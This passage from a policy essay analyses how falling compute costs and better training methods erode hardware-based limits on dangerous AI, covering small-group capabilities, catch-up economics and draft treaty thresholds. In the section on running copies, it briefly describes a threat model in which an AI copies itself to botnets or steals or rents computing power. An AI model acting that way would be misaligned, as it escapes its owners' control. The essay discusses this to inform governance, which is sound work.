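The uncertainty also affects other forecasts. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more chips or human researchers. This happened in 49% of the simulations. It never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. If this feedback loop started, *g* would rise from year to year and the waits in the table would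 be overestimates.

### How much of the gain comes from data?

The Epoch AI essay argues that much of the gain in "algorithmic" efficiency comes from better data rather than cleverer programs. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. At a tenfold gain each year, methods should have become about a million times more efficient in between, yet the two models are not very different in design. Training data changed much more. Developers used to train models on raw web text, but now they filter it heavily, mix it carefully and add text that other models have written for the purpose. They also buy data. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, reportedly had revenue of more than $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related work.

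Distillation can save especially large amounts of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of BERT, a Google language model, with about 3% of the compute used to train the original. This figure leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model, so it measures only what a follower saves. Mertens and colleagues found that Microsoft was the most efficient of the major developers, about 60 times as efficient as a typical small one. Microsoft built its Phi models largely on synthetic text, so this finding fits the argument about data, although models trained on text that resembles test questions may also score higher than their ability warrants.

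The essay does not claim that data explains all of the progress. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found fast progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of web datasets that includes a claimed tenfold gain for one new dataset over older ones, most of which were within a factor of three of each other. Better-filtered web text alone therefore can't account for a factor of a million.

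Gains from data are a bigger problem for hardware controls than gains from new designs that need thousands of chips, because anyone with a copy of a dataset can train on it with whatever chips they have. But the best commercial datasets stay inside the companies that paid for them, and distillation requires access to a stronger model. A small group could benefit from either only as far as someone else had published or sold what it needed.

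### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula applies one value of *g* to everyone, but some improvements help only those with a lot of compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) is the full paper behind Josephson's comparison. It calls these improvements compute-dependent and ones that help at any scale compute-independent.

They measure the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs divided by the compute the new one needs for the same result. For example, the best earlier system for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and the basic transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a gain of more than 20. In their own tests, the compute-dependent methods made the smallest models worse, and this disadvantage disappeared only as the models grew. Josephson estimates that perhaps 99%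 of the cumulative gain in the history of language models came from compute-dependent methods.

Gundlach and colleagues tested the idea by removing modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to the transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold total, but applying the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Even after adding other people's estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a roughly 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

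They found that most of the missing progress came from the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads words one after another. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating this trend to about 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gives a factor of 352 for the switch. A better balance between model size and the amount of data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else only 2.6. Multiplied together, these give about 3,400, much nearer to the earlier estimate. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, however, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 20, less than the factor of 32 from Moore's law over the same length of time.

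These results depend on extrapolating far beyond the experiments. According to the Epoch AI essay, the LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the claim about 2023 extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude. The analysis also does not cover reasoning models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues the opposite about the history, that many small changes added up and breakthroughs like the transformer contributed less. The finding that combined gains fall well short of the product of the separate gains counts against this view, but Gundlach and colleagues leave a factor of 6.5 unexplained, and many small changes might account for it.

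For the group with eight chips, the relevant gain is the one available at 10²³ FLOP, a very large run by the standards of these experiments. That is several times the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage at 352, so the group would get nearly all of the benefit they describe. It would miss only improvements that need still larger runs, somewhere between 10²³ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which neither study measured. If missing them cut the group's own rate from 10 a year to 3, its wait would roughly double, from 3.7 years to 7.8. Among small builders, those with a single gaming computer gain least.

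Dependence on scale also casts doubt on *g* itself. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of transformer each year with more compute. Its efficiency seems to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. Some of the measured progress may therefore come from growing compute budgets, and would stop if the budgets stopped growing. If so, a strict limit on hardware would also slow the efficiency gains that weaken the limit, regardless of how much compute researchers need to discover new methods.

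That may be too hopeful, because researchers adapt to what they have. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress so far has favoured large runs, and gives an extreme example in which better algorithms raise ability only up to a ceiling set by the training compute. But it suggests that a long shortage of compute might lead people to develop methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Controls could therefore encourage the kind of progress that helps a small group most.

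Secrecy could also slow the small group down. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with modest budgets catch up, notes that they could take much longer if leading companies keep their best methods and data to themselves. They would still catch up eventually, as long as the progress that everyone shares did not stop altogether.

### The cost of running a model

A group that has downloaded a model's weights needs compute only to run it. Judging by prices, this also seems to be getting cheaper very quickly, at least per token. Using its line-drawing method on prices, MIRI found that the price per token at a given test score fell by a factor of 37 a year at the median and 82 on its weighted average. OpenAI has given a figure of 40. Epoch AI found factors of 9, 40 and 900 for three levels of ability.

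Users pay for finished work, however, and newer models often write many more tokens to complete it. In a separate study of prices, Gundlach and other colleagues found that the cost of completing a whole set of test questions at a given level of performance fell by a factor of only 5 to 10 a year. They then looked only at open models, to remove the effect of competition on prices, and adjusted for cheaper hardware. The remaining fall, which they attributed to better algorithms, was a factor of about 3 a year.

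The two Alibaba models show that a newer model can take less compute to train but cost more to run. Qwen2.5-72B used 8.5 million tokens to answer the questions in the Artificial Analysis index, which cost $3.40 at about $0.40 per million. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the newer model, took an eleventh of the compute to train, but it reasons at length and used around 60 million tokens. At $0.60 per million, that cost about $38, eleven times as much. The comparison is not quite fair, because the newer model also scored higher and prices vary a lot between providers. At Alibaba's own prices, running the newer model on the index would have cost $151.

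Reasoning models shift some of the work from training to running. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning was worth about ten times as much pre-training compute, at a substantially higher cost per answer. This weakens rules based on training compute, since a model trained below the limit can make up some of the difference by thinking for longer. It also means that hardware controls still have some effect once others have the weights. A group whose chips can hold the model can run a single task cheaply, since a few dozen dollars' worth of rented computing is enough to work through a whole set of hard questions, but it would still need a data centre to run thousands of copies day and night.

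## Whether a small group could complete a dangerous AI

Berglas thought that once AI research was close to its goal, a small team of programmers could finish it. He imagined that the hardware and most of the software would already exist, and the team would supply the last few insights. But the team might instead start with a capable model that somebody else has trained and released, and only need to adapt it. Or everyone may know how to build the system, but nobody has yet trained it on enough chips. How much a few people could do depends heavily on what remains to be done.

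### When only an idea is missing

Small groups have found important ideas. Three researchers at MIT worked out RSA, and eight at Google described the transformer. Inspectors can't detect from outside that someone has had an idea. If a new idea were all that was needed to build a dangerous AI on today's computers, controls on new chips would come too late.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends something close to Berglas's scenario. He recalls that people used to discuss a "brain in a box in a basement", a small team's system that would improve itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little compute. Most safety researchers now treat this as extremely unlikely or already disproved, but Byrnes still largely believes it. He expects a new kind of AI, far more powerful and compute-efficient than today's language models, to appear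 suddenly, before the world has prepared for it.

The human brain is his main reason for thinking that so little compute might be enough. In an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimated that the brain's synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, pass on between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ signals a second. He took 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a very conservative upper limit on what a human-level system would need to run at human speed. An RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, can do about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. His limit applies to a system that engineers have refined for years, so the first version might need much more.

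Readers with experience of AI hardware thought he had left out most of the cost. A graphics card reaches its top speed only on dense tables of numbers, but most of the brain's possible connections don't exist, and most of the real ones are idle at any moment. One reader put the requirement at about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and calculated that moving the data in and out of memory would take 100 gaming cards. Another, who designs chips for running AI, assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, which would take 68 terabytes to store at one byte per connection. He estimated that this would require about 960 data-centre chips and that the whole machine would cost perhaps $50 million.

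Byrnes replied that a program doesn't have to imitate every synapse. If a hundred neurons together do one simple job, a programmer can write code for that job without imitating the neurons. The disagreement is therefore about whether intelligence needs so many parts or whether the brain needs them only because neurons are awkward to build with. Nobody knows enough about the brain to settle this. The two sides ended up with 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷, the same figures that Sotala and Yampolskiy had quoted from Moravec and Bostrom years before.

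Training might also take little compute on Byrnes's assumptions. A thirty-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so a machine that ran at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and learned as efficiently as a person would need 10²³ FLOP to reach the same point. Eight H100 chips can do that in a year. But with eight chips the group would get only one attempt a year, and new kinds of program rarely work the first time. A company with ten thousand times as many chips could try ten thousand variations in that time. The group might also have the right idea without realising it, since much of the transformer's advantage appeared only in large models.

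A human-level system would still be some way from a superhuman one. Byrnes says that AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, took little extra work to get from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play. A reader commenting on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that this took 30 to 300 times as much compute as reaching skilled human play. He expected AI systems that match the best people to gain less than AlphaZero did from each tenfold increase in compute. At the rate he gave, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute. A large company could increase its compute 300-fold, but a group that had used all its chips to reach human level could not.

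An undiscovered design that needs little compute would defeat hardware controls more thoroughly than anything else in this section. The brain is good evidence that such a design is possible, but much weaker evidence that anyone is close to finding one or that a small group would find it before a company with thousands of researchers.

### When the weights are already out

If someone has released a model's weights, or a thief has leaked them, the expensive part of the work is over. A few people can do the rest by training the model a little further for a particular purpose, connecting it to other software and removing its developer's safeguards. The further training can be very cheap, as it was for *s1*.

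Models that run on personal machines are also improving quickly. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, describes a study in which such models correctly answered 88.7% of chat and reasoning questions that needed only one reply. The comparable figures for the best open-weight models were about 23% in 2023 and 48.7% in 2024. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years because both models and chips improved. But questions that need only one reply are fairly easy. In AISI's hacking tests, the leading open-weight model lagged further behind on a long attack than on short tasks.

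Adapting a model mostly redirects abilities it already has, as the imitation experiments by Gudibande and colleagues suggested. A small group could therefore finish a dangerous system by adaptation only if the model it obtained was already nearly dangerous, in which case the model's developer would have done most of the work. To stop such a group, governments would have to prevent the model from being released or stolen.

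### When only scale is missing

Now suppose that the method is public and known to work, but a dangerous system needs a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the speed assumed for the eight-chip group, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the run would take roughly 350 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips would cost about $700 million. A few people with modest means couldn't afford that, and a cloud provider would certainly notice an unknown customer spending that much. The group would also need the practical skill to keep thousands of chips working together.

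Chip controls work best in this case because the group lacks chips, which the controls keep scarce. The group can only wait for the compute requirement to fall, which would take two to twelve years on the previous section's estimates, or find a better method itself. A method that needed a thousand times less compute would cut the rental bill to about $700,000. A good enough method could therefore make up for the lack of chips, but it would have to be a much larger improvement than those researchers ordinarily publish.

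### Would the group be first?

A small group that succeeded would usually find that somebody richer had got there earlier. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They describe the relation between money and results like this:

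performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(investment))

Here *f*ₕ converts money into compute, and *f*ₐ converts compute into performance. Better chips improve *f*ₕ, and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ. Either improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, which helps large investors too.

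Suppose a company can spend $1 billion on a training run and a group can spend $100,000. Suppose also that a certain dangerous ability would cost $10 billion to train today, and that the cost of any given ability falls tenfold each year. The last two columns show what each budget can buy, measured in today's training costs.

| Years from now | Cost of the dangerous ability | What the company's $1 billion buys | What the group's $100,000 buys |
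|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $1 billion | $100,000 |
| 1 | $1 billion | $10 billion | $1 million |
| 3 | $10 million | $1 trillion | $100 million |
| 5 | $100,000 | $100 trillion | $10 billion |

The company reaches the ability after one year and the group after five. By then the company can train a system that would cost $100 trillion today, ten thousand times as much as the one the group has just built. The company's four-year lead depends only on the ratio of their budgets and how fast costs fall. An ability that would cost $10 trillion today would take the company four years and the group eight.

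The example keeps both budgets constant, but as Pilz and colleagues point out, leading companies have raised their spending much faster than everyone else. If the company tripled its budget every year, it would reach the $10 trillion ability after 2.7 years, and its lead time would grow from four years to 5.3.

This order has exceptions. A dangerous specialised model may not need much compute, so a small group could build one as soon as anyone else. A large developer's model may also have a dangerous ability that the developer doesn't know about. Pilz and colleagues warn that incomplete testing can miss abilities, which are then discovered only after the model is widely available, perhaps by people with bad intentions. An outsider could then be the first to misuse the model, even though the large developer built it first.

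The most important exception arises when AI development is controlled. In Pilz and colleagues' model, large investors are free to train whatever they can afford. Under a worldwide ban on large training runs, such as Yudkowsky proposed, companies that obeyed the law would stop advancing, but better methods would continue to reduce the cost of every ability. The access effect would continue without the performance effect. A small group could in time reach an ability that no company had been allowed to build, and the ban would have left an overhang of unused hardware that the group's system could expand into. Berglas's scenario, in which a few programmers reach such an ability first, is therefore more plausible under a ban than without one.

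If the company builds such a system first, it can use its lead time to prepare for the group. Pilz and colleagues suggest that it could use its stronger models to find software flaws before people with weaker models exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even an excellent model may not find a cure for something that a weaker model helped to design. Lead time also helps little if the danger is that any such system will escape its owner's control, because the company's own system could then cause the disaster.

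### Do cheap models catch up?

Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to stay ahead unless performance reaches a ceiling or extra compute brings rapidly diminishing returns. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that returns do diminish fast enough to wipe out most of the lead. They call models with small budgets "meek". Their argument starts from a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. For a well-designed model trained with *C* FLOP, they use this formula:

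loss = 1.7 + 1070 ÷ *C*^0.155

No amount of compute can get the loss below 1.7. Suppose two developers each start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. Better chips and algorithms multiply the effective compute each dollar buys by about 3.9 a year. One developer also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 a year, while the other always spends $1,000. On these assumptions, the gap between their losses peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. It shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years, even though the richer developer is then using more than 300,000 times as much compute as the poorer one, and to about 0.01 after twenty.

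The timing depends strongly on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap keeps growing for nine or ten years. The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were quickly catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro. But when they compared models of a fixed size, as a rough substitute for a fixed training budget, the gap seemed constant or growing. They called this result inconclusive.

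They also doubted that their argument would hold for models that learn from their own experiments instead of human text, or for models that compete directly with one another. Reasoning models already learn partly by trial and error, so the first exception covers many of today's leading systems.

In 2026 the three researchers and two colleagues revised the argument in a new paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They proved that cheap models always converge on the best ones when the measure has a maximum, as any percentage score does. If the measure has no maximum, under fairly mild conditions the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. In chess, their example, a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, so it is as good as any supercomputer in games against people. The stronger program may still win when machines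 play each other.

The same two models can look almost equal on one measure and far apart on another. Suppose that a job consists of many steps and that a single mistake ruins it. If a model makes a mistake on a proportion ε of steps, the longest job that it can finish with probability *q* has about

*n* = −ln *q* ÷ ε

steps. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a job of 69 steps. One that gets 99.9% right has an even chance at 693. The scores per step differ by less than one percentage point, but the better model can do jobs ten times as long. Halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, according to *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, so a richer developer could keep such an advantage for a long time.

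We can't tell which view is right from ordinary test scores, which would converge in either case, or from the published lags of open-weight models. If the length of job that the best models can do doubles every six months, a follower that stays six months behind will always manage jobs half as long. Those followers are also well-funded companies whose budgets have been growing. A better test would be to train a model on the same small budget every year and set it against the best models in open-ended contests, such as attacking a computer network that a leading model defends. If the small-budget model won more often each year, that would support convergence, while a flat or falling win rate would mean that the large investors' advantage was lasting.

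Both views imply that a group with a fixed budget will eventually reach any fixed level of ability, provided that costs keep falling. They differ over how much the leaders' progress protects everyone else. It gives no protection against some dangers, because the harm depends only on a model reaching a certain level of ability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives the example of a model that can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Once a cheap model can do that, the existence of far better models doesn't reduce the danger. The leaders' advantage would matter more in hacking, where an attacker has to work fast, attack many targets and adapt to active defenders.

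### One copy or thousands

A group that has trained or downloaded a dangerous system still has to run it, but running a single copy will probably become affordable quickly. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the gap to the best models closes faster for people who only run models than for people who train them. If running costs fall tenfold, a user can run a model ten times as large, which would normally have taken about 100 times as much compute to train. As costs keep falling, the user can run larger models until even the best one is affordable.

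The number of copies the group could run, however, depends on the number of chips. The estimates here make the generous assumption that the group's eight H100s run a system as efficiently as they train one. If human-level thought takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, as Byrnes supposes, the group could run 32 copies at human speed, a useful but small staff. If it takes 10¹⁷, the group could run one copy at about a thirtieth of human speed. On either figure, the world's 15 million H100-equivalents could run nearly two million times as much. Memory could be an even tighter limit, because eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total, too little for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each.

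The compute needed to run AI models could therefore stay scarce after training had become cheap. This scarcity would protect against some harms more than others. If a harm requires only one correct answer, the group can wait for a single slow copy to produce it. A few slow copies would be much less threatening if the harm required attacking thousands of organisations before they could react, or doing the work of a large research laboratory. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that even when everyone's models are equally good, large companies can protect people by running more copies, or faster ones.

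Extra compute is more useful for doing many jobs than for doing one job better. Letting a model retry the same problem raises its chance of success, but each extra attempt helps less. So a company with a million times as many chips would have less than a million times the advantage on a single problem, though it would come much closer to that if it had a million separate problems to work on.

This limit also assumes that the system stays on the group's own chips. Berglas expected an AI to copy itself to a more powerful computer or to a botnet. A system that was good at hacking might steal computing power, and one that could do paid work might rent it. For running a large model, stolen time on data-centre chips would be far more useful than a botnet. Cloud companies can guard against theft and suspicious customers, so they are important even if nobody trains anything dangerous on their machines.

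### Is information the real obstacle?

People who worry about small groups often assume that these groups lack information and that an AI system could provide it. The best experimental test of this so far comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on a series of tasks that resembled parts of the work of making a virus. One group could use the AI models of mid-2025, and the other had ordinary internet sources.

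The trial found no significant difference between the groups on its main measure. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, and a later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success about a quarter less likely, or more than twice as likely.

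The trial suggests that, for beginners in 2025, practical skill was a bigger obstacle than information. This agrees with what MacKenzie and Spinardi found about nuclear weapons. The trial provides little evidence about experienced biologists, who already have the skill, and none about the considerably more capable models released since. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

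The result may not carry over to building AI, either. A biologist has to handle cells, which can die for reasons a chatbot can't detect. Someone training a model works entirely on a computer, where failures often show up within hours and an AI system can write and run the code itself. Skill still matters, as ByteDance's trouble with DeepSeek's published method showed, but an AI system might supply that skill without having to teach it to anyone.

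### AI systems as the missing experts

The leading laboratories say their systems already do a good deal of AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Anthropic said in the same month that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work.

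Both companies measured their own products, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Their systems also had help that a small group would lack. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. At OpenAI, those people are among the most experienced AI researchers in the world.

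Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) ran an independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers reviewed the results and rejected both. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models may do better. Still, the agents seem to have been much better at carrying out research than at producing results an expert would accept.

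If so, agents would help a small group most with adapting a released model, which is largely engineering. They would help less with finding a new design, because the group would have to tell a real discovery from a plausible failure, and may not have anyone who can. Programming is the part of the work that agents now do best, so a group of strong researchers without programmers would gain more than a group of programmers without research experience, such as Berglas's clever programmers.

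The group also needs access to agents. If it pays for a closed model, the developer can watch for suspicious work and cut off its account. If it uses an open-weight model, it gets weaker agents and must find the chips to run them, which leaves fewer for its experiments. The large laboratories have better agents and can run far more of them, so automated research should increase their lead for as long as they are allowed to use it. Automated research would help the group catch up mainly by speeding up the discovery of methods that need less computing power and that somebody then publishes.

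## How long a limit on computing power would hold

According to premise 5 of the choke-point argument, control over hardware works only for a time, which could mean a few months or several decades. The simplest form of control to test is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. If governments banned every training run above a certain size, the ban would work until better methods made it possible to build a dangerous system with a permitted run.

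### The lifetime of a fixed limit

The formula for how long a small group must wait also gives the lifetime of such a limit. If a dangerous system takes *k* times as much compute as the limit allows, and the compute needed falls by a factor *g* each year, the limit lasts for

*t* = ln *k* ÷ ln *g*

years. Suppose regulators set the limit at one hundredth of what they believe to be the dangerous level. It would last 4.2 years if *g* is 3, the usual baseline, and 2 years if *g* is 10. At 60, one of the fastest estimates, it would last 1.1 years.

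Regulators would have to guess how much compute is dangerous, because nobody can predict what a system trained with a given amount will be able to do. The table shows how long the same limit would last if their guess were wrong by a factor of ten.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (*g*) | Danger begins at a tenth of the expected level | Danger begins where expected | Danger begins at ten times the expected level |
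|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

If the dangerous level is overestimated tenfold, the limit lasts half as long at every rate. If it is overestimated a hundredfold, the limit is useless from the first day, and an error that large is quite possible. On Byrnes's assumptions, a human-level system might need only 10²³ FLOP to train, whereas the largest training runs so far have probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP without producing a superintelligence.

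Regulators could make the limit last longer by lowering it. To keep the same margin of safety, they would have to divide it by *g* every year, and it would soon fall to an amount of computation that ordinary computers can perform. If the limit started at 10²⁴ FLOP and *g* were 3, after five years it would have to be about 4 × 10²¹, which eight H100s can perform in about two weeks. If *g* were 10, it would have to be 10¹⁹, which no inspector could enforce because a single RTX 4090 gaming card could perform that much in a day and a half at full speed.

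### Would a ban slow down better methods?

Researchers measured *g* while companies kept training larger models, which a ban would stop. Followers catch up partly by using the outputs and published methods of leading models, and companies would no longer produce new leading models. Followers could still train on existing models' answers, but this mainly helps them match what those models can already do. If none of those models is dangerous, such distillation would do much less to bring a dangerous system within reach. Some of the measured progress may also come from growing compute budgets, as Gundlach and colleagues suggested, and that part would end when the budgets stopped growing.

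Even a moderate slowdown would make a limit last much longer. With a hundredfold margin, a limit lasts 4.2 years if *g* is 3, more than 11 years if *g* is 1.5, and 25 years if *g* is 1.2. Halving *g* from 3 to 1.5 adds about seven years, while making the limit ten times stricter at *g* = 3 adds only two.

How much a ban would slow the discovery of new methods depends on how much compute discovery takes. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Barnett (2025) estimated this for 36 past innovations in pre-training that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. For each one, he found the paper that introduced it, added up the operations (FLOP) in its reported experiments and noted the total speed of the chips. The experiments in the original transformer paper, for example, took about 4 × 10¹⁹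 FLOP on a machine with eight older Nvidia chips. At the speed assumed for the eight-chip group, one H100 could repeat all of those experiments in little more than a day.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap on the total operations a researcher can use in a given period, and how many under a cap on the speed of the hardware a researcher can own. About half would have been possible with operations capped at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, and about half with hardware capped at eight H100s. A quarter used a negligible number of operations, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without a full training run. Some of these still needed many chips. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training among processors, needed hardware with the rated speed of about 50 H100s.

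The finding has several weaknesses, most of which Barnett points out. He counted only the experiments that researchers reported, so he missed failed attempts and underestimated the compute used. Many methods also need larger tests before anyone will trust them in an expensive run, and those tests often appear in later papers that he didn't count. He could not include the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he left out the later stages of training that produced reasoning models. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would presumably have used it more carefully, so some of the other half might also have been possible.

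A count of innovations is also a poor measure of how much progress would survive, since one may be worth a hundred others. The transformer is in the half that took little computing power to develop, and Gundlach and colleagues credit it with most of the gain in their analysis. Its example suggests that a limit on hardware may not stop new ideas.

Among new methods that took more than a negligible amount of compute to develop, though, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median one in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, so a cap at those levels might start to slow research. But researchers with more chips tend to run bigger experiments, so some of the growth may reflect greater access to chips rather than a need for them. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

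### The agreement drafted at MIRI

Barnett later helped write *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team that restricts research as well as hardware. It is the fullest proposal of this kind, though an earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had already used principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The MIRI treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, and a technical body would run the inspections.

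The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who examine the code and data and check that the developer uses only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Nobody may train an existing model further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and they accept that people will keep using the ones with public weights. The limit on further training would not stop adaptation that needs little compute, such as the training of *s1*, which took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of what the draft allows.

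If a dangerous system would take 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, the main limit leaves a 500-fold margin. That margin would last 5.7 years at *g* = 3, 2.7 years at *g* = 10 and 1.5 years at *g* = 60. The limit has been weakening since the draft appeared in November 2025. After a year at *g* = 3, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what previously took 3 × 10²⁴, about the scale of DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues expected this and left room for it, but every year without an agreement uses up some of that room.

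To enforce the limits, the coalition would need to know where the chips are. Any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to go into a declared facility within 120 days. Owners could keep ownership of their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, then use cameras, power measurements and visits to check what the chips were doing. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training with current methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors could not verify how a facility was using its chips, the owner would have to switch them off.

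The draft treats research as a separate danger to the limits, for reasons much like those Barnett's data suggest. It restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on training methods for use outside monitored facilities and on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, placing auditors in some organisations and protecting whistleblowers.

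Scher and colleagues use a *g* of 3 and recognise that thresholds may have to fall. The technical body would test models from approved runs to see how capable a model can now be made with a given amount of compute. If waiting would be dangerous, its director could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block any lasting reduction. The same veto makes it hard to loosen the limits, which is why Scher and colleagues wanted it. Yet a limit that nobody changes gets weaker every year, so a deadlock favours whoever wants to develop AI faster. An automatic yearly cut that only a unanimous council could cancel would shift the advantage to those who want to go slower, but the draft has no such clause.

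Consensus causes a similar problem with inspections. A member can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and if the whole council agrees, the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. At the start, the council would consist of the two countries most able to cheat, and either could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would therefore have to rely heavily on its own intelligence services to watch the other, and the draft explicitly protects that kind of monitoring.

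### Controls built into chips

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, proposes a compute limit that depends more on the hardware itself. He argued in *Close the Gates* (2023) that people should choose not to build superhuman general-purpose AI. A longer version, *Keep The Future Human*, calls for caps "enforced through law and hardware". He compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

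Aguirre's example limits are 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system, the rated speed of about 100,000 H100s. The training limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. If Aguirre and MIRI agreed on the dangerous level, his limit would fail 6.3 years earlier than MIRI's at *g* = 3, and 3 years earlier at *g* = 10. But it would burden far fewer people, hardly anyone outside the largest companies, and would leave room for a large industry making what he calls Tool AI.

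Aguirre also has a rule for distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's outputs. *Keep The Future Human* counts the larger model's training compute as part of the small model's total. This prevents a company from getting around the limit by training a huge model and selling a small copy. But the rule affects only what is legal, and a group that ignores the law would need no more chips than before.

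Such a plan could begin without a treaty. In Aguirre's example, the American government first asks companies to stop runs above the limit. The request covers any company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips made there. This would give the United States a good deal of influence over developers elsewhere, at least while they depend on its market or chips.

Hardware controls could make a chip report its location, count its operations or stop working unless it regularly received permission. Scher and colleagues describe a version in which several governments would all have to approve each renewal, so that none of them could leave the agreement and keep its chips running. This would address the problem of the thirty-day veto fairly well, because inaction would stop the chips instead of letting them run.

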